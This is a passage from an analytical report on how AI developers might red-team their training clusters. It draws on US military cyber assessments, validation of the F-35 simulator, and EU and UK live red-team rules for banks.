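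Many of the findings concern people and organisations, which a replica of the network would have left out. In 2016, the specialist teams that commands could call in to defend their networks were often slow to deploy and could do little when they arrived. The process for deploying them still had gaps in 2025, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Red teams made nine visits to military buildings in fiscal 2025 and found physical weaknesses that would help an intruder get into the networks.

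Some units rely on defences that another organisation runs. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2022, describes such defences failing without the units' knowledge. A unit that built a replica of its own network would probably have included a simple stand-in for the outside defences, and the stand-in would have worked.

Live attacks also showed that compliance with security rules was a poor guide to security. By 2016 most of the systems that DOT&E assessed met the main requirements, yet red teams kept getting in. Once inside, they often used stolen login details and the network's own tools, and the defenders' sensors couldn't distinguish this from legitimate use. Defenders had to look for unusual behaviour, and few had the tools to do so. A replica can test how well defenders spot unusual behaviour only if its background activity is realistic.

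### What commanders won't allow

In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, told all the commands to assess their critical missions under realistic cyberattack within three years. Exercise planners then expected red teams to take part, but the commands severely limited the attacks because they didn't treat cyber defence as a training goal. Five years later, DOT&E wrote that the authorities still "seldom allow fully representative cyber-attacks".

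The planners set these limits because an attack that shuts down the network for two days would ruin an exercise in which staff practise moving troops and supplies. DOT&E accepts such caution when an attack could endanger people, but otherwise wants fewer restrictions. *Cyber Assessment Program*, DOT&E's report on fiscal 2021, warns that the limits give commanders and their staff a false sense of confidence. Staff who have only experienced mild attacks may wrongly conclude that they could handle a serious one.

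Even under the restrictions, a test can show how intruders get in, how far they can go and whether anyone notices, because a red team can prove that it could delete a database without actually deleting it. But the test can't show how long staff would take to restore the database or whether they could do their jobs without it. In fiscal 2022, a decade after the chairman's order, DOT&E still had limited data on whether the commands could keep operating under an advanced attack.

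Exercise controllers partly fill this gap by simulating the damage. Red team leaders help them work out how an intrusion would have affected the mission, and the controllers add those effects to the exercise. For example, they might tell staff that a database is gone. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, describes a more direct method for the transponders that identify friendly aircraft. DOT&E developed tools that safely reproduce the effects of an attack in aircraft flying during exercises.

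An AI developer could combine a live intrusion with simulated damage in the same way. Once the red team has proved it can write to the checkpoint storage, the control team could declare the latest checkpoints corrupt. Engineers would then have to decide which older checkpoint to trust and practise restoring it on spare machines while the real run continued. This would test their judgement and much of the recovery process. But simulated damage includes only effects that someone has thought of, so it would not have revealed the bug and the power equipment that together doubled the stall in Meta's 98,000-GPU experiment.

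Red teams need somewhere other than live networks to carry out attacks that do real damage. DOT&E wrote in 2016 that cyber ranges may be the only acceptable environment where red teams can fully carry out the attacks an advanced nation-state would use.

### The National Cyber Range

The National Cyber Range is the Pentagon's best-known cyber range. DARPA, the research agency that also ran the exercises on Plum Island, developed it from 2009 to 2012. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office responsible for test facilities, then took it over.

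The range's staff build a temporary network for each event. They start with a description of the system the testers want to study, then use automated tools to set up the machines and install the software. Many of the nodes (the computers and other devices on a network) are virtual machines, but staff can connect real equipment where a virtual version isn't good enough. Other software imitates the network's users, for example by sending email and browsing websites, so that the red team has ordinary activity to hide in. Instruments record the attack, and afterwards the staff wipe the machines so that no malware or secret data remains for the next user.

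The range's staff can wipe everything, so the red team is free to destroy the network. Testers can also rebuild it and repeat an attack with a single defence changed. That is much harder on a live network, where the staff will have learned from the first attack and the system may have changed since.

But a newly built network, like a staging environment built from the official template, has no forgotten accounts or hasty repairs unless somebody adds them on purpose.

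The range has a stated capacity of up to 40,000 nodes. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight in each server has 12,500 servers, so the range could in principle include a node for every server. But an ordinary virtual machine has no GPU or high-speed network card, so 12,500 of them would match the cluster's number of servers without reproducing the traffic of a training run.

### Too few ranges and too little traffic

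In 2011, budget cuts were making the Pentagon's four cyber ranges for classified work unsustainable. The ranges received more money in fiscal 2013, but demand also grew. By 2016, Cyber Command, which runs US military operations in cyberspace, was training 133 new teams, the commands wanted more realistic exercises, and Congress had just required cybersecurity assessments of all major military programmes. DOT&E expected the existing ranges to fall short of this demand.

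The Test Resource Management Center had upgraded the National Cyber Range and planned to build more like it. It had also installed small local ranges at sites including Pacific Command and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so that users there needed to send less data to a distant range. DOT&E thought the new investment should help, but it objected to a decision to put different organisations in charge of training ranges and testing ranges, because training and testing needed the same scarce facilities.

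Someone also has to design a realistic network for each test, so more hardware alone wouldn't have been enough. National laboratories had shown that they could create such environments quickly, and DOT&E wanted more of these environments. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's report on fiscal 2025, still asks for networks that resemble real targets. It also calls for ranges that can generate both neutral and malicious traffic to test the tools of the military's cyber forces. Without neutral traffic, defenders can assume that everything they see comes from the red team, which makes the test too easy.

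A shortage of skilled attackers limits tests on both ranges and live networks. Demand for the military's red teams more than doubled in the seven years to 2016, while private companies hired away many of their members. DOT&E reported similar shortages every year from fiscal 2021 to 2023. An AI developer could also build an excellent replica and then find that nobody who can imitate a foreign intelligence service is available to attack it.

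### Red teams that stay for months

A typical exercise or test lasts one or two weeks, while an intruder might spend months inside a network. In 2013 DOT&E and Pacific Command agreed that one assessment a year wasn't enough. DOT&E then organised the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, in which existing red teams work on a command's live networks for long periods. A team can explore quietly, gain more privileges, move between machines and wait for a good moment to attack.

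The work depends on standing ground rules, which are long-term agreements that allow a red team to operate on a command's networks all year round. Pacific Command and Northern Command had signed such rules by 2016. DOT&E's public reports don't give their terms. A developer that wanted a similar agreement for a training cluster would need to settle at least these points:

- Which systems may the red team never touch?
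- Who can stop the operation, and how quickly?
- What should the red team do if it discovers a real intruder?
- How will it protect the access it gains? A hidden way into the cluster that stays open for six months could also let in someone hostile.

One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams in several parts of the world, supporting exercises at Indo-Pacific Command (formerly Pacific Command) and Transportation Command. Under this system, the long-term teams hand over their access to the red teams in the exercise, so those teams don't have to spend much of their week or two breaking in. In fiscal 2025, red teams also used access gained at one command to prepare attacks on others, as a real adversary might.

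DOT&E reported in 2016 that the persistent red teams had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed.

### The effect of time and the effect of testing live

For that finding, DOT&E compared long operations with short exercises, both on live networks. DOT&E reports no case in which a red team spent months on a range copy of the same networks, so the finding doesn't show that live tests are better than replicas, or how much a long test on a replica would have missed.

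Extra time may not fully explain why the persistent operations found weaknesses that earlier exercises missed. DOT&E describes the earlier exercises as less realistic as well as shorter. It had also created a group of experts in advanced attack techniques to help plan and carry out the persistent operations. In fiscal 2021, it compared its red teams with real attackers and listed separate problems that included too little time on the network, unrealistic rules of engagement, limited tools, weak techniques and a lack of planning for whole campaigns. The persistent force may have reduced several of these problems at once. Some of the weaknesses it found may also have been too new for the earlier exercises to catch.

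If the red team needed the extra time mainly to search, it could have searched a good replica just as thoroughly. A firewall rule that has been wrong for five years will also be wrong in an accurate copy of the configuration, and a red team with enough time will probably find it on either system.

A live network also changes during a long test, which gives the red team new opportunities. An administrator might log in to a machine that the red team already controls, or an engineer might open a connection during an outage and forget to close it. On a replica with no real staff, nothing like this would happen even in six months unless the organisers had planned it.

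A developer could estimate how much each effect matters by checking, for each weakness found in a long live test, whether a replica built on the first day would have contained it. If the replica would have contained most of them, the developer could safely find many of them by giving the red team more time on a replica. DOT&E's public reports don't sort findings this way. They are good evidence that a red team should have months instead of weeks, but weak evidence about whether it should spend that time on a replica or the live system.

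### Laboratory results and a thinking opponent

DOT&E has more direct evidence, from tests of offensive cyber tools, on how realistic a replica should be. The US military would use these tools to disrupt an enemy's systems. To save time and money, the tools' developers often skipped testing or did only a little in a laboratory. Commanders were then reluctant to rely on the tools because they didn't know how much disruption to expect or how long it would last.

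In fiscal 2016, DOT&E sponsored several tests that put a tool through a whole operation against a thinking opponent. The findings "differed greatly" from the limited laboratory results and revealed significant problems that the laboratory tests had missed. Developers used the findings to improve the tools and reduce unwanted side effects. DOT&E says such tests can be quick and cheap.

A laboratory test could mislead commanders about how long a tool's effects would last. Suppose a tool shuts down a server. In the laboratory, the server stays down and the developers record a success. In a real attack, an administrator might restart it ten minutes later, or notice the intrusion and disconnect the attackers. The tool would have worked as its developers intended, but a commander counting on a day of disruption might get only ten minutes.

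This evidence favors realistic ranges over simple laboratories, but it doesn't show that live tests are better than ranges. The military can't rehearse on an enemy's working network, so the more realistic tests presumably also used a substitute. DOT&E recommended that the military use its improved ranges for more tests of this kind.

The evidence is also limited, because DOT&E gives no figures, covers only a few tools and doesn't separate the effect of an opponent from that of testing a whole operation. As an operational testing office, it also has some interest in showing that laboratory tests are inadequate. Still, its explanation is plausible, and its fiscal 2021 report names the features that developers often leave out: a representative environment, systematic changes in conditions and a thinking opponent.

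Defensive tools also depend on the people using them. Tests during development of the Joint Regional Security Stack, a new set of network security equipment, showed that defenders couldn't use it effectively. The Army and Air Force installed it anyway, without operational testing.

An AI developer that attacks an unattended replica can find out whether an exploit works. To learn whether the red team could use the exploit to steal the weights, the developer should add defenders who can disconnect machines, change passwords and make mistakes. Even if the defenders knew about the exercise, the test would be more informative than one without them.

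### The assessments from 2021 to 2025

The live assessments have continued, although commanders remain cautious about disruption:

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Long-duration red teams | Realistic disruption during exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | At six commands, but only "part-time" | Seldom allowed |
| 2022 | 49 | Six operations | Seldom allowed |
| 2023 | 50 | Supported seven commands | More realism at several commands, but too narrow a range of effects |
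| 2025 | 72 | Six campaigns | Controlled, low-impact effects |

The totals for 2023 and 2025 are sums of the events DOT&E lists. Its categories changed between the two years, so the increase may partly reflect a different way of counting.

DOT&E labels only one assessment in fiscal 2022 and one in fiscal 2023 as a range event, and its 2025 list has no such category. Some of the other assessments may have used ranges, and other parts of the military do use them. But if commands forbid severe attacks on live networks and the assessment programme rarely uses a range, the programme will rarely test severe attacks. A developer could make the same mistake if it kept dangerous attacks off its live cluster but didn't set aside the time and staff to try them on a replica.

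Some defences have improved. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not break into the headquarters networks, or could not move around them after being given access. DOT&E credits the commands' work on security, but says in the same report that red teams are far less capable than advanced attackers, so their failure doesn't show that a foreign government would fail too. A year later, most of the commands and services that DOT&E assessed had effective defences at the edges of their networks, but red teams that got past those defences generally succeeded.

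In fiscal 2025, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E credits the specialist defenders on board and the prepared responses they gave crews before each assessment. This is evidence that preparation helps, but a crew that has just received instructions is likely to be more alert than on an ordinary day.

Red teams have also had trouble getting permission to test commercial clouds. In fiscal 2021 and 2022, the Pentagon's contracts didn't let it independently test the cloud companies' infrastructure, even where the cloud held classified data. By fiscal 2023, its main cloud contracts and a new law required such tests, but limited access was still preventing them. An AI developer that rents its training cluster could face the same problem. A replica would help little, because the developer can't accurately copy infrastructure it isn't allowed to inspect. The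 developer should negotiate permission for security tests before signing the contract.

### Systems that are too busy to test

The military also needs replicas of systems that it can't spare for testing. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, DOT&E reported that the organisations responsible for nuclear command and control lacked the capacity to operate their systems and test them at the same time. By 2023, DOT&E was paying for a high-fidelity virtual copy of some of the older systems, though the copy still needed validation. Red teams could use it for attacks that would be difficult on the working networks, and engineers could use it to test new defences.

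Missile defence has a similar problem. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, nobody had rigorously tested the whole missile defence system against cyberattacks in realistic conditions, partly because real-world events had made some components unavailable. The Missile Defense Agency did run cyber tests in laboratories with real hardware. Between July and September 2024, it separately tested an interceptor system, the command software and two types of radar.

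Separate tests can find flaws in each part but miss an attack that starts in a radar and spreads to the command software. Similarly, a developer that tests its training cluster's storage, scheduler and identity system one at a time could miss an attack that spreads from one to another. The developer's replica should include the connections between these systems, even if each system is much smaller than the original.

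DOT&E's chapter on test resources for fiscal 2025 also says the Pentagon may consider testing digital copies of the systems that its cyber forces use, while the originals support real operations. This tentative suggestion comes in a passage about tools for cyber operators and is not a plan to copy all the military's networks.

These tools include the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a collection of software and equipment that Cyber Command uses to train for and carry out its operations. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that nobody ran an operational test of the whole collection in fiscal 2024 or 2025. Some parts went through limited tests, but their developers change them so often that the military's testers can't keep up. DOT&E says proper testing will require regular test dates and investment in test facilities.

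Frequent changes would also put a digital copy out of date quickly, and testers might then spend months attacking software that the operators no longer used.

A training cluster can be just as busy, and its software may change just as often. But unlike a nuclear command system, it doesn't have to work all the time. A developer can leave a gap between training runs, when a red team could attack the real machines without putting a run at risk. The test would, however, lack the traffic of a real run.

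## The F-35 simulator and its validation against live flights

In 2023 the Pentagon approved a replica, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), for part of the initial operational test of the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Pilots sit in copies of the F-35's cockpit, inside domes that show the view outside, and fly against simulated enemies. Other pilots fly the enemy aircraft from simpler cockpits, and software simulates the missiles, the air defences and the surroundings. Pilots flew 64 of the test's 153 mission trials in the JSE, and the Pentagon waited for those trials before it approved full-rate production.

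### Why flights over a range were not enough

Most of the test used real aircraft. Schmidt (2024), then the director of DOT&E, told Congress that test teams had completed 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live-weapon events.

The ranges could not supply a realistic enemy. DOT&E (2024) describes trials in which F-35s defended airspace against attackers played by American fighters, mostly F-16s and F/A-18s. The hardest trials were supposed to include opponents of the F-35's generation, but only one trial did. When the testers ran short of attackers, aircraft that had been "shot down" came back as new ones. The ranges were also too small. The Nevada range measures 120 by 50 nautical miles, and DOT&E says in its chapter on test resources for fiscal 2025 that modern weapons need far more space than such ranges have.

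The same chapter gives security as another reason to use the JSE. It doesn't explain why, but a foreign satellite or ship could presumably record the signals of a secret jammer used in the open air.

Even the real flights relied on simulation. Testers can't fire missiles at crewed aircraft, so computers calculated each missile's path and determined which aircraft were hit. Another model put missile warnings on the F-35 pilots' displays. It assumed that the aircraft's sensors tracked missiles perfectly, and it could show a missile as detected by radar even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E concludes that the model very probably gave pilots better warning than they would get in combat, which sometimes biased the results in the F-35's favour. Nobody could measure the size of this bias, because the necessary tests against live missiles would have been too dangerous.

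A red team exercise that combines a live intrusion with simulated damage has the same weakness if nobody has checked the damage model.

### Four years of delay

The Pentagon originally hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023). Defense One (2024) attributes the delay to technical problems with the simulator and to the COVID-19 pandemic. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, its report on fiscal 2022, DOT&E still doubted that the trials would be finished by the end of August 2023.

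| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Original target for the production decision |
| June 2021 | Last open-air event, a missile trial |
| 1 September 2023 | A committee approves the JSE for the test, with limitations |
| 8 September 2023 | DOT&E allows the official trials to begin |
| 21 September 2023 | Testers complete the 64 trials |
| February 2024 | DOT&E delivers its classified report |
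| March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |

The trials took three weeks at most. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers fiscal 2023, lists 11 trials against attacking aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 in which some F-35s fought the enemy's defences while others bombed targets. Almost all of the delay came from building the simulator and showing that it could be trusted.

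Breaking Defense (2023) reports that Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the trials ended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Program Manager* describes the full-rate decision as moot in many ways, because production was already near its maximum. An AI developer could face a similar problem if its replica took so long to build that the training run ended before the red team could attack anything.

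### How the simulator won approval

The approval process had the three stages that Ani and colleagues define for testbeds: verification, validation and accreditation.

In September 2023, after verification against its specification, the JSE still had 65 known deficiencies in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and other forces. DOT&E reviewed how the testers would compensate for them and decided that the trials would be adequate, so a replica with known faults can still be useful.

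The testers validated the JSE's models by comparing them with measurements from the open-air trials and from earlier flight and ground tests. For example, engineers can measure how far away a real F-35's radar detects a certain target, then check whether the simulated radar detects it at the same distance. Such comparisons need good recordings, so the F-35s in the open-air trials carried a pod in the weapons bay that recorded data from their sensors, warnings and weapons.

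The F-35 programme's executive committee then accredited the JSE for the initial operational test only. DOT&E stresses that the approval covered a "relatively narrow range of threats and operational conditions", and that nobody can reliably extrapolate the results to more advanced enemies or harder conditions. The programme also had to certify that the JSE was ready, and DOT&E had to approve the trials, so the people who had built the simulator could not declare it fit for use on their own.

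### Where the simulator was better, and where it was worse

DOT&E found the results of whole missions in the JSE more credible than those from the open-air trials, because the simulated enemy was more realistic. It relied on real flights to assess individual parts of the aircraft, especially the radar and electronic warfare equipment, because the JSE's models were not detailed enough to predict how that equipment would perform once installed.

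A replica of a training cluster would probably have the opposite strengths to the F-35 simulator, because a single server is much easier to copy than the whole cluster with its traffic and staff.

The JSE also left out breakdowns. In 13 of the 20 open-air trials that combined air combat with bombing, the testers could not fly the planned groups of four matching F-35s because too few were in working order. In the simulator, every planned aircraft took part. The simulated results therefore show how F-35s perform when all the planned aircraft are available. In fiscal 2023, an average of only 30% of the US fleet was fit for all its assigned missions. Tests on a replica of a cluster could similarly overstate how well its defenders would do if all the replica's sensors worked but some of those on the live cluster had failed unnoticed.

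Outsiders can't check how closely the JSE matched the flights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024), the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained DOT&E's report through a freedom of information request, but censors had removed the mission results. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgement of DOT&E, which had approved the trials.

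### Conditions nobody has flown

Validation of the JSE is weakest where the simulator is most useful, because the Pentagon needed it to reproduce enemies that the ranges could not provide. There were therefore no flights against those enemies to compare it with. Testers could check many of the parts separately, such as the F-35's radar against a known target, but they had to assume that the parts would also behave correctly together in a battle more crowded than any they had flown.

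The simulated enemy weapons are even harder to check, because the US can't test most of the real ones. DOT&E says that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the US can build validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for Navy ships had only two models of enemy weapons that US intelligence agencies had validated.

An AI developer can take measurements on its own cluster, but it will have no live data on attacks it would never risk there, such as revoking every credential during a training run. If the replica recovers from that attack in 20 minutes, the developer can't check the whole estimate, but it can check some of the steps, for instance by timing how long the live identity system takes to issue a hundred new credentials to test accounts.

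### How the approval went out of date

The committee approved the JSE for the F-35 running 30R02 software, which testers had flown in the open-air trials. By then, the military had already put two later versions into service, in 2021 and 2022. DOT&E considered the older software acceptable for the initial test because the updates had added few new capabilities. The approval did not cover later versions, so testers did not use the JSE to evaluate them.

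The next approval is for version 30R08, which first flew in December 2021. DOT&E expected that approval in fiscal 2026, according to its fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. A year later, its *F-35 Lightning II* gave the date as early fiscal 2027, about five years after that first flight. Developers had planned three versions of 30R08 but needed at least 13. In fiscal 2025, testers filed 17 reports of deficiencies in it, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier software, so it would have been a mistake to assume that results from the old simulator still held.

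Copies of the simulator can also differ from one another. The Air Force planned to open a second site in Nevada with the old model of the F-35, while engineers at the original site in Maryland were already installing the new one.

### What DOT&E now asks of simulators

In the introduction to its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E calls for verification, validation and accreditation to be repeated "rigorously and continuously", with statistical comparisons between simulated and physical tests. For the F-35, DOT&E wants the programme to pay for a new model of the aircraft for the simulator with each software release. The programme had planned to fund only two more after the one for software release 30R08.

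DOT&E also wants the JSE to include more types of aircraft, weapons and radar, enough to simulate the first night of a war against a major power. It still wants live tests, and asks for longer flight corridors for missile tests, partly to collect the data needed to validate simulations.

Its other main request is for cyberattacks in the simulator. The red teams that test the F-35's own computers have had to use permanently grounded aircraft, which engineers also use to develop software, so the red teams can't risk disrupting them. Red teams can face the same limit in a staging environment that engineers rely on every day. The F-35 programme has set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber tests, although its transfer was late. There is also a shortage of testers, and only three of the nine cyber tests planned for fiscal 2025 took place.

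DOT&E proposes that testers first use real equipment to find out what an attack does to the aircraft's systems, then reproduce those effects in the JSE simulator to see whether pilots could still complete a mission. A developer could do something similar by attacking one spare server, recording what fails, and causing the same failures across a large replica.

### Approving a replica of a training cluster

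Flights from 2018 and 2019 were still useful for validating the F-35 simulator in 2023 because the physics of an aircraft hardly changes. A software update doesn't alter the shape of the wings or the way radar waves travel. But damage and repairs to the aircraft's surface can change its visibility to radar, and DOT&E complains that nobody has measured this in flight since the initial test.

Much less stays the same on a training cluster. The servers may last for years, but accounts, permissions and firewall rules can change daily, so configuration drift could make an annual approval worthless within a day. It makes more sense to approve the replica for particular questions, and to let each approval lapse when something that the answer depends on changes. For example:

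| Question the replica may answer | Comparison with the live cluster | The approval lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Does this exploit work on our servers? | Hardware models and software versions on both | Engineers update the firmware, drivers or operating system |
| Can a researcher's account read the checkpoints? | The same account tries to open a harmless file in the same storage area on both | Anyone changes accounts, permissions or network routes |
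| Would copying the weights set off an alert? | Someone copies a harmless file of the same size on both, during training on the live cluster | Alert rules or normal traffic change |

The last comparison is a small live test, which the developer needs to trust the replica's results on alerts. The test covers only one way of copying the weights. If the red team finds a slower or better hidden way on the replica, the developer can't infer much from the test about whether the live cluster would detect it.

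Frequent approval would be impractical for the F-35 because each comparison may need aircraft, pilots and a range. On a cluster, a program can compare thousands of settings in minutes and withdraw an approval when it finds a relevant difference. The copying test takes more effort, but engineers could repeat it after each change to the alert rules.

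## Supervised attacks on live business networks

The F-35's testers needed a simulator because they couldn't put a realistic enemy on a range. A bank can hire a red team to act as a realistic enemy, and regulators in the UK and the European Union (EU) require the most important banks to do so. The red team attacks the systems that handle customers' money while those systems are in use, and the bank's defenders don't know about the test.

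### The rules in the UK and the EU

The Bank of England launched the UK's scheme, CBEST, in 2014. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, regulators require firms that are systemically important to the UK's financial sector to undergo CBEST tests, in which testers attack live production systems.

In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a handbook for similar tests. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists 20 countries that have adopted it.

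The EU then made such tests compulsory through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26, reproduced by Springlex, requires a test at least every three years, though authorities can change the frequency for individual companies. The test must cover several or all of the company's critical functions and run on the live production systems that support them. A bank can still use replicas for its other security tests, but an attack on a replica wouldn't meet this requirement.

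In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the European Commission, like NIST, favours secret tests because forewarned staff are more alert. It also says that conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, and so don't assess an attack on a whole company and its people. Both points support testing on live systems, but the regulation cites no comparison between live tests and tests on replicas.

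The regulation covers these companies:

| Type of company | Which ones need a test |
|---|---|
| Banks | Those officially classed as systemically important, and parts of their groups |
| Payment companies | Those with more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years |
| Electronic money companies | The same, or more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
| Central securities depositories and central counterparties, which settle and guarantee trades | All |
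| Electronic trading venues | Those with the largest share of a national market, or over 5% of the EU market, for certain securities or derivatives |
| Insurers | Those with premiums above €1.5 billion and reserves above €10 billion that also meet further size criteria |

The authorities can exempt a company on this list if its importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and they can add other companies. The Commission restricts the tests because they are complex and risky.

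### A test from start to finish

An EU test begins when the authority notifies the company. Within three months, the company must name the head of its control team and submit a project plan and a code name for the test. Within six months, it must submit a scope document that lists all its critical functions, explains why each is in or out of the test, and sets preliminary "flags", the targets that the red team will try to reach. For a bank, a flag might be the ability to approve a large payment. The company's board and the authority must both approve the scope.

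In the next phase, threat intelligence, an outside company spends about four weeks investigating who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. The company looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and useful details that employees have posted online. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. At most one may be based on a hypothetical future threat.

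According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the red team takes two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a detailed plan. The plan states which techniques the team may use and what help it might need.

The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks, which is much longer than the one or two weeks of a typical US military exercise but shorter than the military's longest red team operations. The red team tries to get into the network, move through it to the flags, and get out, and it reports to the control team at least weekly. If a defender detects the attack, the control team has to find a way to continue the test without revealing it to more people. It also has to keep the defenders' response from going too far, for example by stepping in before someone calls the police. Defenders can therefore show how they detect and contain an intruder, but the test may end before they have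 to handle a full crisis.

If a red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up" in the form of information or access. For example, if the bank's staff ignore every phishing email for three weeks, the control team might give the red team an ordinary employee's account. The ECB justifies this help by arguing that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. Leg-ups also let the red team look for weaknesses behind a strong defence. But a red team that was given an account hasn't shown that an outsider could steal one, so its report must list every leg-up.

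If secrecy becomes impossible, the red team and the defenders can continue the test together as a last resort. In one method, called catch-and-release, the defenders detect the red team and then let it resume the attack.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The red team has four weeks to write its report. For each step in the report, the defenders then list what they detected and the log entries that recorded it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay their actions together. The replay can show whether the logs, the alerts or the analysts missed a step, and so what needs fixing. The two sides also work together on attacks they couldn't try earlier, sometimes on the live systems.

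Finally, the company writes a repair plan, due within eight weeks of the authority confirming that both sides' reports are complete. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the people responsible. It must also cover the risks of leaving the weakness alone and, where relevant, the risks of repairing it. A requirement to assess repair risks might have helped NASA, where installing a security update led to the oven fire.

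A company can't pass or fail the test. The authority only certifies that the test followed the rules.

If the company uses all the time allowed for each step and the attack lasts 12 weeks, the process takes more than 14 months, not counting the authority's reviews. The attack takes less than a fifth of that time.

### How the rules limit the damage

The European Commission warns that these tests could crash systems, interrupt services, or lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The EU regulation and the ECB's framework contain several safeguards:

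- The control team's members need enough seniority to make decisions about risk, and some of them must be in a position to learn what the defenders have detected.
- The control team assesses the risks before the attack and keeps reviewing them. It has to consider harm to other companies and to the financial system as well as to its own.
- The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or critical services. The ECB says the control team may order a temporary or complete halt at any time.
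- The red team may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, make uncontrolled changes to data or systems, destroy equipment without permission, or attack systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB also wants contracts to forbid blackmail, threats and bribery.
- The company checks before the test that it can restore its systems from backups. Afterwards, the red team removes its malware and hidden ways in, and securely deletes any passwords it has collected.
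- An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, five references and insurance. Companies can depart from these requirements only in exceptional circumstances.
- Test managers from the authority follow the whole test. The authority approves the scope, the threat intelligence and the attack plan.

Some companies may use their own employees as the red team, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers.

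The regulation also addresses the damage defenders can do. An analyst who believes criminals have broken into a payment system might disconnect it, leaving customers without the service even though the red team had done nothing harmful. A company that assessed only the red team's actions could easily overlook this risk. Someone on the control team has to see the defenders' decisions quickly enough to intervene.

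Because these tests are not allowed to interrupt critical functions, a bank doesn't learn how long it would take to restore its payments after a real attack. US military exercises have the same limitation.

Neither the EU regulation nor the Bank of England's published findings for 2025 describes a test that disrupted a live service. This makes a low rate of disruption plausible but doesn't prove it. The regulation sets rules rather than recording results, and the Bank publishes its findings to teach firms about weak defences, so a brief outage might not appear in either. The companies also have good reasons to keep an accident private.

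### What 13 CBEST assessments found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The red teams simulated foreign governments, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts, and some did not adequately separate their software development systems from the ones that served customers.

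The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The Bank doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the count doesn't give a success rate. It also doesn't show how many weaknesses there were, because a red team could use one stolen password in several tactics.

The Bank also reports that the firms' ratings of their own threat intelligence exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings don't contradict the red teams' findings, because threat intelligence is only one part of security. A firm that relied on the ratings alone would not have tested its help desk.

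These problems weren't new. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* had also stressed basic security practices. The Bank doesn't identify the firms in either year, so the repetition doesn't show that any particular firm failed to fix its weaknesses.

A replica would probably have missed some of the weaknesses found in 2025:

| Weakness in the live company | Would a replica have revealed it? |
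|---|---|
| Passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders | Probably not, unless the builders copied the staff's own files |
| Help desks that didn't verify callers | Only if the written procedure left out the check, or the real help desk answered the calls |
| Staff who responded to deceptive messages | No, unless the same staff took part without knowing it was a test |
| Poorly tuned alerts | Partly, if the replica had the same alert rules and realistic traffic |
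| Weak separation of development from production | Only if the replica included both environments and the real connections between them |
| Accounts with too many permissions | Yes, if the builders copied the live accounts |
| Unpatched or inconsistently configured systems | Yes, if the builders copied the live systems instead of the official template |
| Poor encryption of stored data | Probably, if the replica used the same storage settings |

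The Bank reports no matching attacks on replicas of the 13 firms' systems, so the answers in the table are judgements. A firm could check some of them with fairly little effort after a live test by seeing which of the weaknesses found also exist in its staging environment.

Copying more of the live system into a replica can put the live system at risk. If engineers copy employees' files to make the replica more realistic, they also copy any working passwords in them, and an intruder who reaches the replica can use those passwords on the real network. A staging environment connected to production can also give an intruder a way in. A red team would miss that route if the company cut the connection before the test to protect the live system.

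A company can find some of these weaknesses without staging an attack. A program can search shared folders for passwords, and an auditor can read the help desk's procedures. A live test adds evidence about whether staff follow the procedures and how far an attacker can get by combining several small mistakes.

Even a thorough live test soon goes out of date. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST assessments limited "point in time" tests and says they should supplement a firm's own continuous testing. Facebook's configuration changes suggest how much a network could change between tests. Each device in its backbone network goes through about 12 changes a week, which would add up to nearly 1,900 in three years.

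### Two American organisations, two results

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also runs red team tests on live networks, but only for organisations that ask for them. In August 2026, it published an advisory on simultaneous tests of two unnamed organisations, one in government and one in the water sector.

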